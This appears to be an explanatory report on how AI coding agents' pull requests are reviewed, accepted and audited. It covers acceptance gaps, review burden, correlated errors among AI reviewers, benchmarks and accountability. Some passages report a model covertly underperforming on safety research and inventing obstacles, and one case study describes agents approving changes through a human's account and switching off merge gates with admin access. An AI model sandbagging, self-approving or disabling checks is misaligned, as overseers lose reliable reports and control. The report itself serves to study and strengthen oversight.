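| Five repositories, January to June 2025 | A review or comment from another account | 11% |

Within one sample, the result is 61 or 84 percent depending on whether AI reviewers count. The type of repository also matters. Many popular projects may have one main developer, who runs the agent and merges its work, while the five repositories in the last row are busy projects with several maintainers. Duma and colleagues also count a pull request as unreviewed if someone approved it without commenting.

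Even the 11 percent depends on attributing each comment to the owner of the account that posted it. In one of the five repositories, the agent framework crewAI's, 220 of 283 agents' pull requests had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that a "crew of AI Agents" had done the review. In 162 of them, it was the only comment from another account, but Qi and colleagues count it as a maintainer's.

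The most encouraging result for human oversight comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 toward the steady rate for people's work, about 14 percent, by early 2026. They looked only at merged pull requests, which leaves out those that went unmerged because nobody read them. They interpret the fall as developers first merging agents' work unchecked and then learning to review it. Part of the fall could also come from a change in who uses agents, if teams with established review habits adopted them later than individuals did.

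They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that seems to show the opposite trend, with reviewers approving more of agents' work and commenting less over time. Both trends could be real if more pull requests now have a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

### Most of the acceptance gap comes from people merging their own work

Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all by Devin, with 953 by people in the same five repositories. Here, "third party" means any account other than the one that opened the pull request.

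| Step | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| A third party reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| A third party approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Approved pull requests merged at almost the same rate whether an agent or a person had written them, so Qi and colleagues attribute agents' lower overall merge rate to the approval step. But their figures suggest that approval explains the smaller part of the gap. If agents' pull requests had been approved as often as people's, with nothing else changed, about 56 percent would have merged. If agents' unapproved pull requests had instead merged as often as people's unapproved ones, about 73 percent of all agments' pull requests would have merged.

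When a person's pull request was merged without approval, its author merged it 88 percent of the time. People in these repositories were often allowed to merge their own work without anyone's consent, while agents mostly weren't. Much of the gap in acceptance therefore seems to come from differences in decision authority rather than judgments about quality. Acceptance rates were 39 percent for agents and 35 percent for people when counting only merges by someone other than the author.

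The approval gap varies by repository. At crewAI, third parties approved 11 percent of agents' pull requests and 72 percent of people's. At Airbyte, which makes software for moving data, they approved 43 percent of agents' and only 10 percent of people's, since people there usually merged their own work. By subtraction, the combined rates in the other three repositories were about 44 percent for agents and 56 percent for people. But agents' overall lower approval rate also appeared in a separate set of 358 fixes for slow software from a wider range of repositories, where third parties approved 24 percent of agents' fixes and 41 percent of people's.

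In one case at crewAI, a person merged an edit that an agent had earlier proposed without success. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that it said duplicated information in the prompt. An AI-written review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days for inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The edit's content can't explain the different outcome, but the developer may have been able to ask a colleague directly for a review.

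### A project's history predicts acceptance better than the change does

The largest part of Qi and colleagues' study covers 1,105 fixes for slow software that six agents had proposed and that projects had merged or closed by October 2025. Projects merged 57 percent of them. Acceptance was 73 percent for Codex and Claude Code, 50 percent for Copilot and 30 percent for Devin. These rates don't rank the agents by skill, because the developer who ran the agent merged more than 80 percent of the accepted fixes from Codex and Claude Code, while someone else always had to merge Copilot's and Devin's.

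People often merged their own agents' pull requests quickly. Of 306 such merges, 209 came within an hour, and 97 percent of those had no human comment. The owner of the audio project wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line fix from Codex after four minutes, although the code never filled the cache that was supposed to make it faster.

A project's history with agents was the strongest predictor of whether it accepted a fix. Projects that had merged at most 40 percent of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33 percent of the new fixes, while those that had merged over 90 percent accepted 84 percent. Projects accepted 37 percent of fixes from agents they had never seen and 70 percent from agents whose work they had merged at least 20 times. The agents may have earned the projects' trust, or projects that like agents' work may keep asking for more.

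By contrast, Qi and colleagues found no sign that tests, measurements or a fuller description made acceptance more likely. But when an AI judge that couldn't see the outcomes compared 40 pairs of merged and rejected fixes, each pair from the same project and agent, it picked the merged one in 33. The content of a fix may therefore matter in ways the researchers' categories didn't capture. Merged fixes tended to replace existing code, while rejected ones more often added new mechanisms.

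Smaller changes are generally more likely to be merged. The median merged fix changed 90 lines and the median rejected fix 159. Farrag cites two studies of agents' pull requests that found the same pattern, and one of them, by Destefanis and colleagues, found it for every agent. Among the performance fixes, though, the difference appeared for Copilot but not for Codex or Devin. Splitting a large change in two probably makes it easier to review, but these correlations don't show that it would raise acceptance, because agents' large changes may also come from their hardest tasks.

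People usually don't explain why they reject an agent's performance fix. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61 percent of 480 rejections, and 37 percent of the fixes were closed within a day without any human comment.

| Stated reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Inactivity | 9% |
| The fix was incorrect or made something worse | 8% |
| Rejected design | 6% |
| Doubt about the speed gain | 6% |
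| Another change had replaced it | 5% |

Almost all the closures for inactivity came from Devin's rule of closing a pull request after a week without activity, so some "rejections" weren't anyone's decision. Studies of other kinds of work had similar findings. Farrag reports that Ehsani and colleagues found that most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. Acceptance and rejection rates are therefore equally poor estimates of how often agents' code is right or wrong.

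Maintainers with too many pull requests might want to predict which ones to review first. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models on what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens. Their best models predicted acceptance with F1 scores above 0.95. F1 combines precision and recall, the two measures used in the Windows Vista study. These scores are less impressive if projects accepted most of the pull requests in the sample. With an acceptance rate of 80 percent, always predicting "accepted" would score 0.89.

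Features of the description were among the most useful for these models. This seems to contradict Qi and colleagues, but the text may be useful because agents have recognizable styles, so it indicates which agent wrote the pull request. In the performance fixes, the median description was 39 words for Codex and 393 for Copilot. Pansuriya and colleagues had much less success predicting the number of comments or the time to merge. A team can't easily predict how much time a review will take, which makes it harder to decide whether a change is worth reviewing.

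### What reviewing agents' work costs

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The increase is modest for any one change, but it adds to the work of reviewing more pull requests. If a team's pull requests double and each needs 11.8 percent more rounds, its reviewers have about 2.2 times as many rounds to complete.

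Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common, 78 percent said they had more pull requests to review, and 58 percent called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a major problem. The researchers collected 3,873 email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

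Survey respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely."

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring that shouldn't change behavior | 52% | 20% |
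| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The type of change mattered more to respondents than who had written it. Most would accept AI-written cleanup without further explanation, but few would accept security code that way, whoever wrote it. AI authorship reduced acceptance most for restructuring, where a reviewer has to believe that nothing else has changed and tests may not catch it if something has. The real reductions are probably smaller than those in the table, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation.

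Reviewers have responded by asking for more before they start a review. Two-thirds want the checks to pass first, 57 percent want a clear description, and 42 percent want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Without these, reviewers have to figure out the purpose of the change and test the code themselves, which the person who ran the agent has avoided doing. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt."

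Reviewers' response to AI-generated pull requests can also hurt newcomers. One reviewer "stopped writing long educational comments" on pull requests that look like unedited AI output. Someone who used AI carefully and wanted to learn could lose that help too. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18 percent lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions.

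### More code, but a smaller increase in releases

If reviewing and releasing software still take people's time, faster coding should produce a smaller gain in finished software than in code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including Microsoft's records of when developers started using AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than with a current non-user, because many apparent non-users may use AI privately.

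The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Activity | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for people's time at the next stage. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output is

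Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is what arrives from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling X raises Y by only 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26 percent if people put in no more effort.

Code review is probably part of the bottleneck, but it can't account for most of the shrinkage, because the largest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, comes between lines of code and commits, before anyone opens a pull request. Agents may write longer code for the same result, or developers may throw away much of what agents write.

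The number of releases could also understate the gain, because each release may contain more. By these figures, the number of pull requests per release nearly doubled. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps in any of four large app marketplaces, although the number of new apps grew in most of them. The data provide little evidence about software that companies build for their own use. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, a problem that Demirer and colleagues' matching and tests with non-AI tools reduce but don't remove.

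Honeycomb reports a similar increase in its own merges. Its busiest weekdays went from about 30 merges in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, though the average weekday in June had 42. Honeycomb also reorganized, hired engineers and invested in its internal tools over the same period, and says it can't separate the effects. The median engineer's output rose about 45 percent after a new Claude model came out in February 2026, while the most productive engineers' output rose much more.

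Production incidents at Honeycomb grew along with merges, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The second-quarter figure is 2.9 times the 2024 level, while merges were at roughly 2.5 times their earlier level. Honeycomb reports strain on the teams that handle these incidents, which a count of review hours would not include.

Some of the new merges replaced work that people used to write themselves. In April 2026, Honeycomb introduced an agent that writes a change on its own after an engineer requests it. Honeycomb merged three of the agent's changes that month, 13 in May, and 70 in four weeks of June, or 8.4 percent of all merges in that period. Nobody supervises the agent while it writes, so review is the first chance for a person to catch its mistakes.

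## Which errors get caught and which reach users

An agent's change may go through several checks before it reaches users: the agent's own tests, the project's automated checks, an AI reviewer, a human reviewer and a trial release to staff. The escape rate is the share of faulty changes that get past all of these checks. It depends on how many faults each check catches and on whether the checks catch different faults.

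### Why a second reviewer can add little

Suppose 100 changes to an online shop are faulty and a reviewer catches 60 of them. A second reviewer, which also catches 60 percent of faults, then reads the same changes. If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second catches 60 percent of the remaining 40, or 24, and 16 get past both reviewers. If the second reviewer tends to overlook the same kinds of faults as the first, it might catch only 20 percent of the 40, or 8, and 32 get past both.

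Testing each reviewer alone wouldn't reveal the difference, because the reviewer with the shared blind spots still catches 60 of the 100 faults. But the first reviewer had already found 52 of those 60.

For any number of checks, the escape rate is

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ),

where each d is the share of faults a check catches among those that got past the earlier checks. A weak check that looks for different things can therefore be worth more than a strong one that repeats the last. A test that caught only 30 percent of the 40 remaining faults would let 28 through, fewer than the 32 that escape the strong reviewer.

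A reviewing agent can miss an error because it lacks information or because its training resembles that of the agent that wrote the code. If a coding agent misreads a contract's refund terms, it may write a refund rule and a test that both repeat the mistake, so the test passes. A reviewer built on another company's model may also miss the mistake if it sees only the code and the test. Giving that reviewer the contract would probably help more than changing its model.

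### What people catch

Human reviewers missed some bugs long before coding agents existed. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft. Developers and managers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, but only a small share of review comments concerned defects, and most of those pointed out minor logic errors. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. The share of comments about defects doesn't show how many defects reviewers caught, because reviewers have none to report when a change is sound.

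Reviewers may understand AI-generated code less well than code written by people. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14 percent said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and confidence is a poor measure of how many faults a reviewer finds.

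Another danger is automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output less carefully than it deserves. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that teams could come to treat a clean review by OpenAI's reviewing agent as a guarantee of safety. The effect of less careful checking depends on the type of fault. In the invented example below, a careful person catches 40 percent of the faults they see, and a relaxed one 20 percent.

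| Type of fault | What the AI catches | Escape: careful person, no AI | Escape: AI and careful person | Escape: AI and relaxed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 60% | 60% | 24% | 32% |
| Wrong business rule | 5% | 60% | 57% | 76% |

If the human reviewer checks less carefully once an AI also reviews the code, the team still catches more logic errors than it did before, but it catches fewer wrong business rules. A team can reduce this risk by telling people what the AI can't judge and asking them to concentrate on that. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes about software, reports that a team lead at Linear, which makes project-tracking software, leaves most bug-finding to agents and spends his own review time on whether a change fits the system and solves the right problem.

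### What AI reviewers catch

Whether that division of work is safe depends on how many bugs the agents find. In October 2026, GitHub released a public test for code-review agents. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the test as using representative pull requests and drawing its list of known issues from several sources. When Foma queried the leaderboard on October 11, the top entry, a version of Copilot's reviewer, had found 26 percent of the confirmed issues, and 87.8 percent of its findings were real.

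Other tests give very different results. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) turned issues from SWE-bench into review tasks with known defects. The best review agent tested found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* reports that the review tool Greptile caught 82 percent of bugs in its maker's test and 45 percent in a competitor's test on the same five repositories. Greptile's test had only 50 cases, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. DeepSource is also a vendor, so it has an interest in the argument.

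GitHub has since updated its reviewer to run several AI reviewers separately on the same change and combine their findings. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives GitHub's estimates for the three versions.

| Version | Reviewers | Issues caught | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four, which vote | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
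| Balanced | Three, plus one that checks their findings | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | Eight across three models, plus one that checks and combines their findings | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Balanced's 61 percent doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 26 percent, because GitHub had changed the product and the two figures come from different pull requests. Neither figure is a share of all the faults present, because nobody has a complete list of them. A reviewer's score on a test tends to be lower when the test's makers find more issues.

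Which version is worth paying for seems to depend on how much a harmful change could cost. With the earlier invented figures, a 0.2 percent chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected loss per change is $100. Balanced catches four more percentage points of harmful changes, which saves $4 for an extra $0.99. Max catches another six points, which saves $6 for an extra $6.72. If the potential loss is $2 million, those six points save $240. These estimates assume that the reviewers catch harmful faults as often as other issues. GitHub also tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so part of its lead may come from a different mix of changes.

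Voting, as in Lite, removes false alarms but also loses some real bugs. If each of four independent reviewers has a 40 percent chance of noticing a bug, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will notice it, but only a 52 percent chance that it will get the two votes needed under a two-vote rule. The extra reviewer in Balanced and Max can instead investigate a finding that only one reviewer made. In GitHub's example, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

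### A quiet reviewer makes a poor approver

OpenAI deliberately trained its reviewer to miss some faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want it to report a finding only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F > 0.

Here p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is what a correct finding saves, V is the cost of having a person check it, and F is the further cost of a false alarm. Suppose a correct finding saves $100, checking it costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $20 in lost trust. The reviewer should report the finding if p is above 25 percent. For a style problem that would save only $12, p should be above about 94 percent.

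Reporting only errors that are at least 25 percent likely is a sensible rule for an assistant, but it becomes dangerous if the same agent can approve changes. Suppose the agent estimates a 15 percent chance that a shop's new refund rule is wrong, so it posts nothing. That does little harm if a person was going to read the change anyway. But if no findings means approval, the shop merges the refund rule despite the 15 percent chance of error.

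An agent that approves changes therefore needs a separate, much lower threshold for sending a change to a person. If a change has a 15 percent chance of causing a $50,000 loss and human reviewers catch 30 percent of such faults, a human review is worth up to $2,250. A false alarm leads to one human review, which the change would have received anyway before the company automated approval. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction for training, where OpenAI accepts oversensitive checks because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding annoyance to developers.

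An agent can also introduce faults when it acts on a review. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a change that passed 16 of 17 tests before review. A Claude Sonnet agent given only a summary of the review changed four lines, and the score stayed the same. When given the full bug analysis, it restructured the code across eight files, and the change then passed only 8 tests. Across 16 tasks, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines with the full review and 19 with the summary. A Claude Opus agent changed 11 with the full review and 9 with the summary, so the problem may depend heavily on the model. Whatever the model, a fix made in response to a review needs the same checks as the original change.

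### When the reviewer resembles the author

Kerner reports that 47 percent of the survey's respondents said their organizations relied on AI coding agents to review code those agents had written. OpenAI does this too, using the same underlying model to write code and to review it.

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a code change, compared with 53 percent of its comments on people's pull requests. In a separate test on known issues from OpenAI's own codebase, the reviewer found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster when it had less computation available. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's work as on people's, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull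 requests may differ.

The gaps are consistent with shared blind spots, but the faults in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test on known issues also couldn't include any that people had never noticed. A fairer test would give a person and Codex the same tasks and have the same agent review both sets of code. Adding a reviewer from another company would also help, because a gap that appeared only for OpenAI's reviewer would point to shared blind spots.

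*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence, from outside code review, that models make the same mistakes. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were individually more accurate. The accuracy result suggests that changing suppliers may do less to avoid shared errors as models improve.

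Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of AI judges. Across ten judges, the average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. As a result, the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n equally correlated measurements gives the same answer:

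n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21).

With n = 10, this is about 3.5. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The dependence was even stronger among the study's accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

A similar calculation shows what correlation does to the two reviewers who each catch 60 percent of faults.

| Correlation between their misses | Faults that escape both |
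|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.21 | 21% |
| 0.67 | 32% |
| 1 | 40% |

An error correlation of 0.21 makes most of a ten-judge panel redundant, but it has a limited effect on the benefit of using two reviewers. The figure may not apply to code, because the judges' errors probably included false alarms as well as misses. Still, it suggests that a company should get much more from its second reviewer than from its eighth.

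GitHub's results also slightly favor combining different models. On ReviewBench's 219 pull requests, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2 percent of critical bugs, while the best setup with one model caught 61.3 percent, so the pair missed about 13 percent fewer. Two independent reviewers that each caught 61.3 percent would together have caught 85 percent. The pair probably fell short of that partly because both models miss some of the same bugs, but they also had to split the budget, so each could do less than it would have done alone.

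A different kind of AI judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized decision models on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models, even when run at higher effort. Sending only low-confidence cases to a second judge wouldn't catch these errors, because the first judge made them with high confidence. For code, a test that runs the program or a person who knows the refund contract is more likely to add new information.

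A company can measure how much two reviewers' blind spots overlap by testing both on a set of known faults and counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second catches.

### What passing tests leaves open

Code that passes its tests isn't necessarily ready to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They would have rejected many that had passed the tests. For each rejection they gave a main reason: the change didn't do its job, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The maintainers reviewed the same changes that the tests had graded, so harder tasks can't explain the disagreement.

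Newer coding tests are designed to grade by the maintainer's standard. Cognition, the maker of Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. In Anthropic's comparison the next month, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1 percent. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to maintain, so not all of the failures are bugs that would hurt users.

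Reviewers also have to judge whether the tests fit the change. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 pull requests by agents with the same number by people. It used the V-Model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with the kind of test that checks it. For example, new logic in a function calls for a unit test, which tests that function alone, while a change to an interface calls for a test that runs both sides together. An AI judge assessed three of the pairs, and a fixed rule assessed the one for unit tests. The table shows how often each kind of change appeared without evidence of the matching test.

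| Work in the pull request | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a requirement | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| Changing how the whole system behaves | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Changing an interface | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Changing a function's logic | 42.3% | 48.4% |

Dautovi and Wu found that agents did better than people, contrary to their prediction, although the difference for interfaces was small enough to be chance. Agents added tests in 32.5 percent of their pull requests, compared with 23.7 percent for people, and linked to an issue more than twice as often as people did.

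These results are weak evidence that agents check their work better. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for issue links, added tests and size, the agents' advantage on the three AI-judged pairs shrank by 34 to 60 percent, and the difference on the fixed rule could easily be zero. Agents may score well partly because their pull requests look thorough to an AI judge.

Dautovi and Wu's method also missed their accuracy threshold of 80 percent, agreeing with the final human labels only 4 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The two people who labeled the sample barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If people can't agree on what counts as adequate verification, a policy that tells an agent to approve only "well-tested" changes is too vague.

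A team can automate part of that policy. In 21 of the 77 cases where the AI judge wrote that a pull request added no test, the change contained a test file. A simple program can check for the file without making that mistake. It can also run a bug fix's new test on the old code, where the test should fail. If the test passes on both versions, it doesn't show that the agent fixed anything. Someone who knows the contract still has to check whether the test follows the right refund rule.

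### Poor work that contains no bug

An agent can also perform below its ability without leaving an obvious fault. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that staff had seen its GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

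The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved work like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

Code review is poorly suited to catching this kind of failure, because a reviewer sees the solution the agent submitted and not the better one it dropped. The finding doesn't show that agents hold back on ordinary product work, but if an agent reports that a faster checkout page is impossible, the reviewer may find nothing wrong with the slow one. OpenAI detected the gap by comparing matched tasks under different descriptions. A company could occasionally run the same comparison, or give a task to another company's agent when the first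 one reports that it can't be done.

### Faults that appear after the merge

If the number of changes rises enough, more faults can reach users even when a smaller share of them goes uncaught.

At Honeycomb, AI went from writing almost none of the new code to writing at least 82.6 percent of it by June 2026, while incidents rose roughly in line with merges. If AI-written changes had been several times as dangerous as the ones they replaced, incidents should have grown much faster than merges. But agents may have taken the easier work, and the company's other improvements may have prevented some incidents, so AI-written code could still be riskier on equally difficult tasks. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but they give no figures.

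Few of these comparisons separate the author of a change from the difficulty of the task.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | Does it control for task difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and maintainers, by METR | The pull requests | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra on safety and capabilities research, by OpenAI | Matched coding tasks | Largely |
| Agents' and people's tests, by Dautovi and Wu | Repository, date within 90 days and approximate size | No |
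| Known issues in Codex's and people's code, by Trębacz and colleagues | The reviewer and its computing budget | No |
| Reverts and incidents for RADAR and other changes, by Adams and colleagues | The company | No, because RADAR selects safer changes |
| Incidents before and after AI, by Honeycomb | The company | No |

Neither of the two comparisons that control for difficulty compares agents with people. A pull request's size is a poor measure of its difficulty, as the one-line refund rule shows. Even by size, only 56 percent of the pull requests that Dautovi and Wu matched had a partner in the same band.

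A company could settle the question for its own code by randomly assigning tasks to an agent or a person, using only tasks that either could do. Both groups' changes would go through the same review, and the company would count reverts and later bug fixes for several months. If 2 percent of people's changes needed a revert, the company would need about 3,800 tasks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent among agents' changes. A medium-sized company could run this trial, because it needs far fewer tasks than one based on rare incidents. The company should also count the faults that review caught in each group, because equal revert rates could mean either that agents write equally good code or that reviewers are working harder to make up for worse code.

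## Who is accountable for a change an agent wrote or approved

When a faulty change reaches users, someone has to explain it, fix it and bear the cost. When coding agents write or approve changes, these duties may fall to different people, including people not named in the record. Suppose Ana asks an agent to change how an online shop rounds refunds. A second agent reviews the change and approves it through Ben's GitHub account. The shop then underpays several thousand customers.

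| Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the change? | An agent, at Ana's request |
| Who decided to accept it? | Ben's account approved it, but Ben may never have seen it |
| Who can explain it? | Perhaps nobody, once the agents' sessions have ended |
| Who bears the consequences? | The customers at first, then the shop, and possibly Ana or Ben |

When one person writes a change and another reviews it, the pull request names both, and a colleague can ask either of them to explain it. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that the usual controls assume the author stays available for such questions. When an agent writes the change, a colleague can't question it after its session ends.

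Reviewers seem to want somebody they can ask about a change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which probably draws on the same survey as Rahman and colleagues, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, and they valued a clear statement of who owned the change. These answers are self-reported, so reviewers may behave differently when they have 20 pull requests waiting.

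### Approvals in the technical lead's name

The most detailed evidence on who decides comes from Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team that builds credit-analysis software. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), written by the company's technical lead, covers all 786 pull requests merged into its product repository between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. The other two engineers also used agents.

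GitHub's records show which account acted. To find out when an agent was using the account, Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for commands that opened, approved or merged a pull request, and matched each command to the resulting event on GitHub. In a hand check of random samples, all 15 approval matches and 14 of 15 merge matches were correct. The files covered only Manji's machine and went back only to September 14, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

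Manji associated 657 of the 786 pull requests (84 percent) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and Manji inferred the other 428 from the account that opened them. Transcripts were available for 342 of those 428, and an agent session had opened 330 of the 342.

From September 28, someone other than the author had to approve each of the team's changes. Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests after that date, and an agent submitted every approval. Normally, one of Manji's sessions first reviewed the code and made sure the automated checks had passed.

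From October 3, GitHub enforced the rule without interruption. By the end of the study, the team had merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, excluding routine updates by a dependency bot, and all had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27 percent), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried an agent's marker. For these 57, GitHub's record showed one person approving another's work, but it may have been one agent approving another's.

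Manji decided some of the 71 and had an agent pass those decisions on, but left others to agents with instructions to review critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, and GitHub stores the same entry for both, so nobody can work it out now. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that if the audited party keeps the only record of an approval, that record can be identical whether or not a person approved the action, so an auditor can't tell the two cases apart.

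An engineer approved the other 192 merges, but agents took part in some of those reviews. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, while the engineer checks their findings and decides whether to block the change. This engineer usually read a good part of the changed code but not every line. That is still delegation, but the engineer keeps more real authority than someone whose agent submits the approval.

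Manji directed the agents at the company under study, chose which incidents to record and managed both engineers who answered the survey. The period of full enforcement lasted only two weeks, and the study can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Its main finding is still credible because it reflects badly on Manji's own process and the counts come from GitHub's records and saved commands.

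### How changes got past the gate

Manji also wrote a four-step check that uses GitHub's records to determine whether each merge had the required evidence.

1. Find the exact version of the code that the pull request contained when it merged.
2. Look for an approval of that version by an account other than the author's, given before the merge and not later withdrawn or replaced.
3. Find the latest run of the required test on that version that started before the merge.
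4. Pass the merge only if the approval exists and the test finished successfully before the merge.

The check doesn't depend on GitHub's enforcement, so it can find merges that enforcement missed. The whole study needed only about a thousand read-only requests, few enough for a company to run the check on a schedule.

| Period | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 103 (26%) |
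| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Full enforcement, all branches | 273 | 267 (98%) |
| Full enforcement, main branch only | 263 | 263 (100%) |

The later failures are more instructive than the early ones, most of which are unremarkable because the company hadn't adopted the rule yet and administrators could merge without approval.

In the transition period, agents switched the gate off. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During an emergency security fix that began the next day, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it afterwards. Agent sessions made every change to the gate that Manji found in the transcripts. They could do this because they were using an administrator's account.

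On October 1, while the gate was off, a merge script checked a summary status instead of the required test's result and recorded four merges as having passed. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

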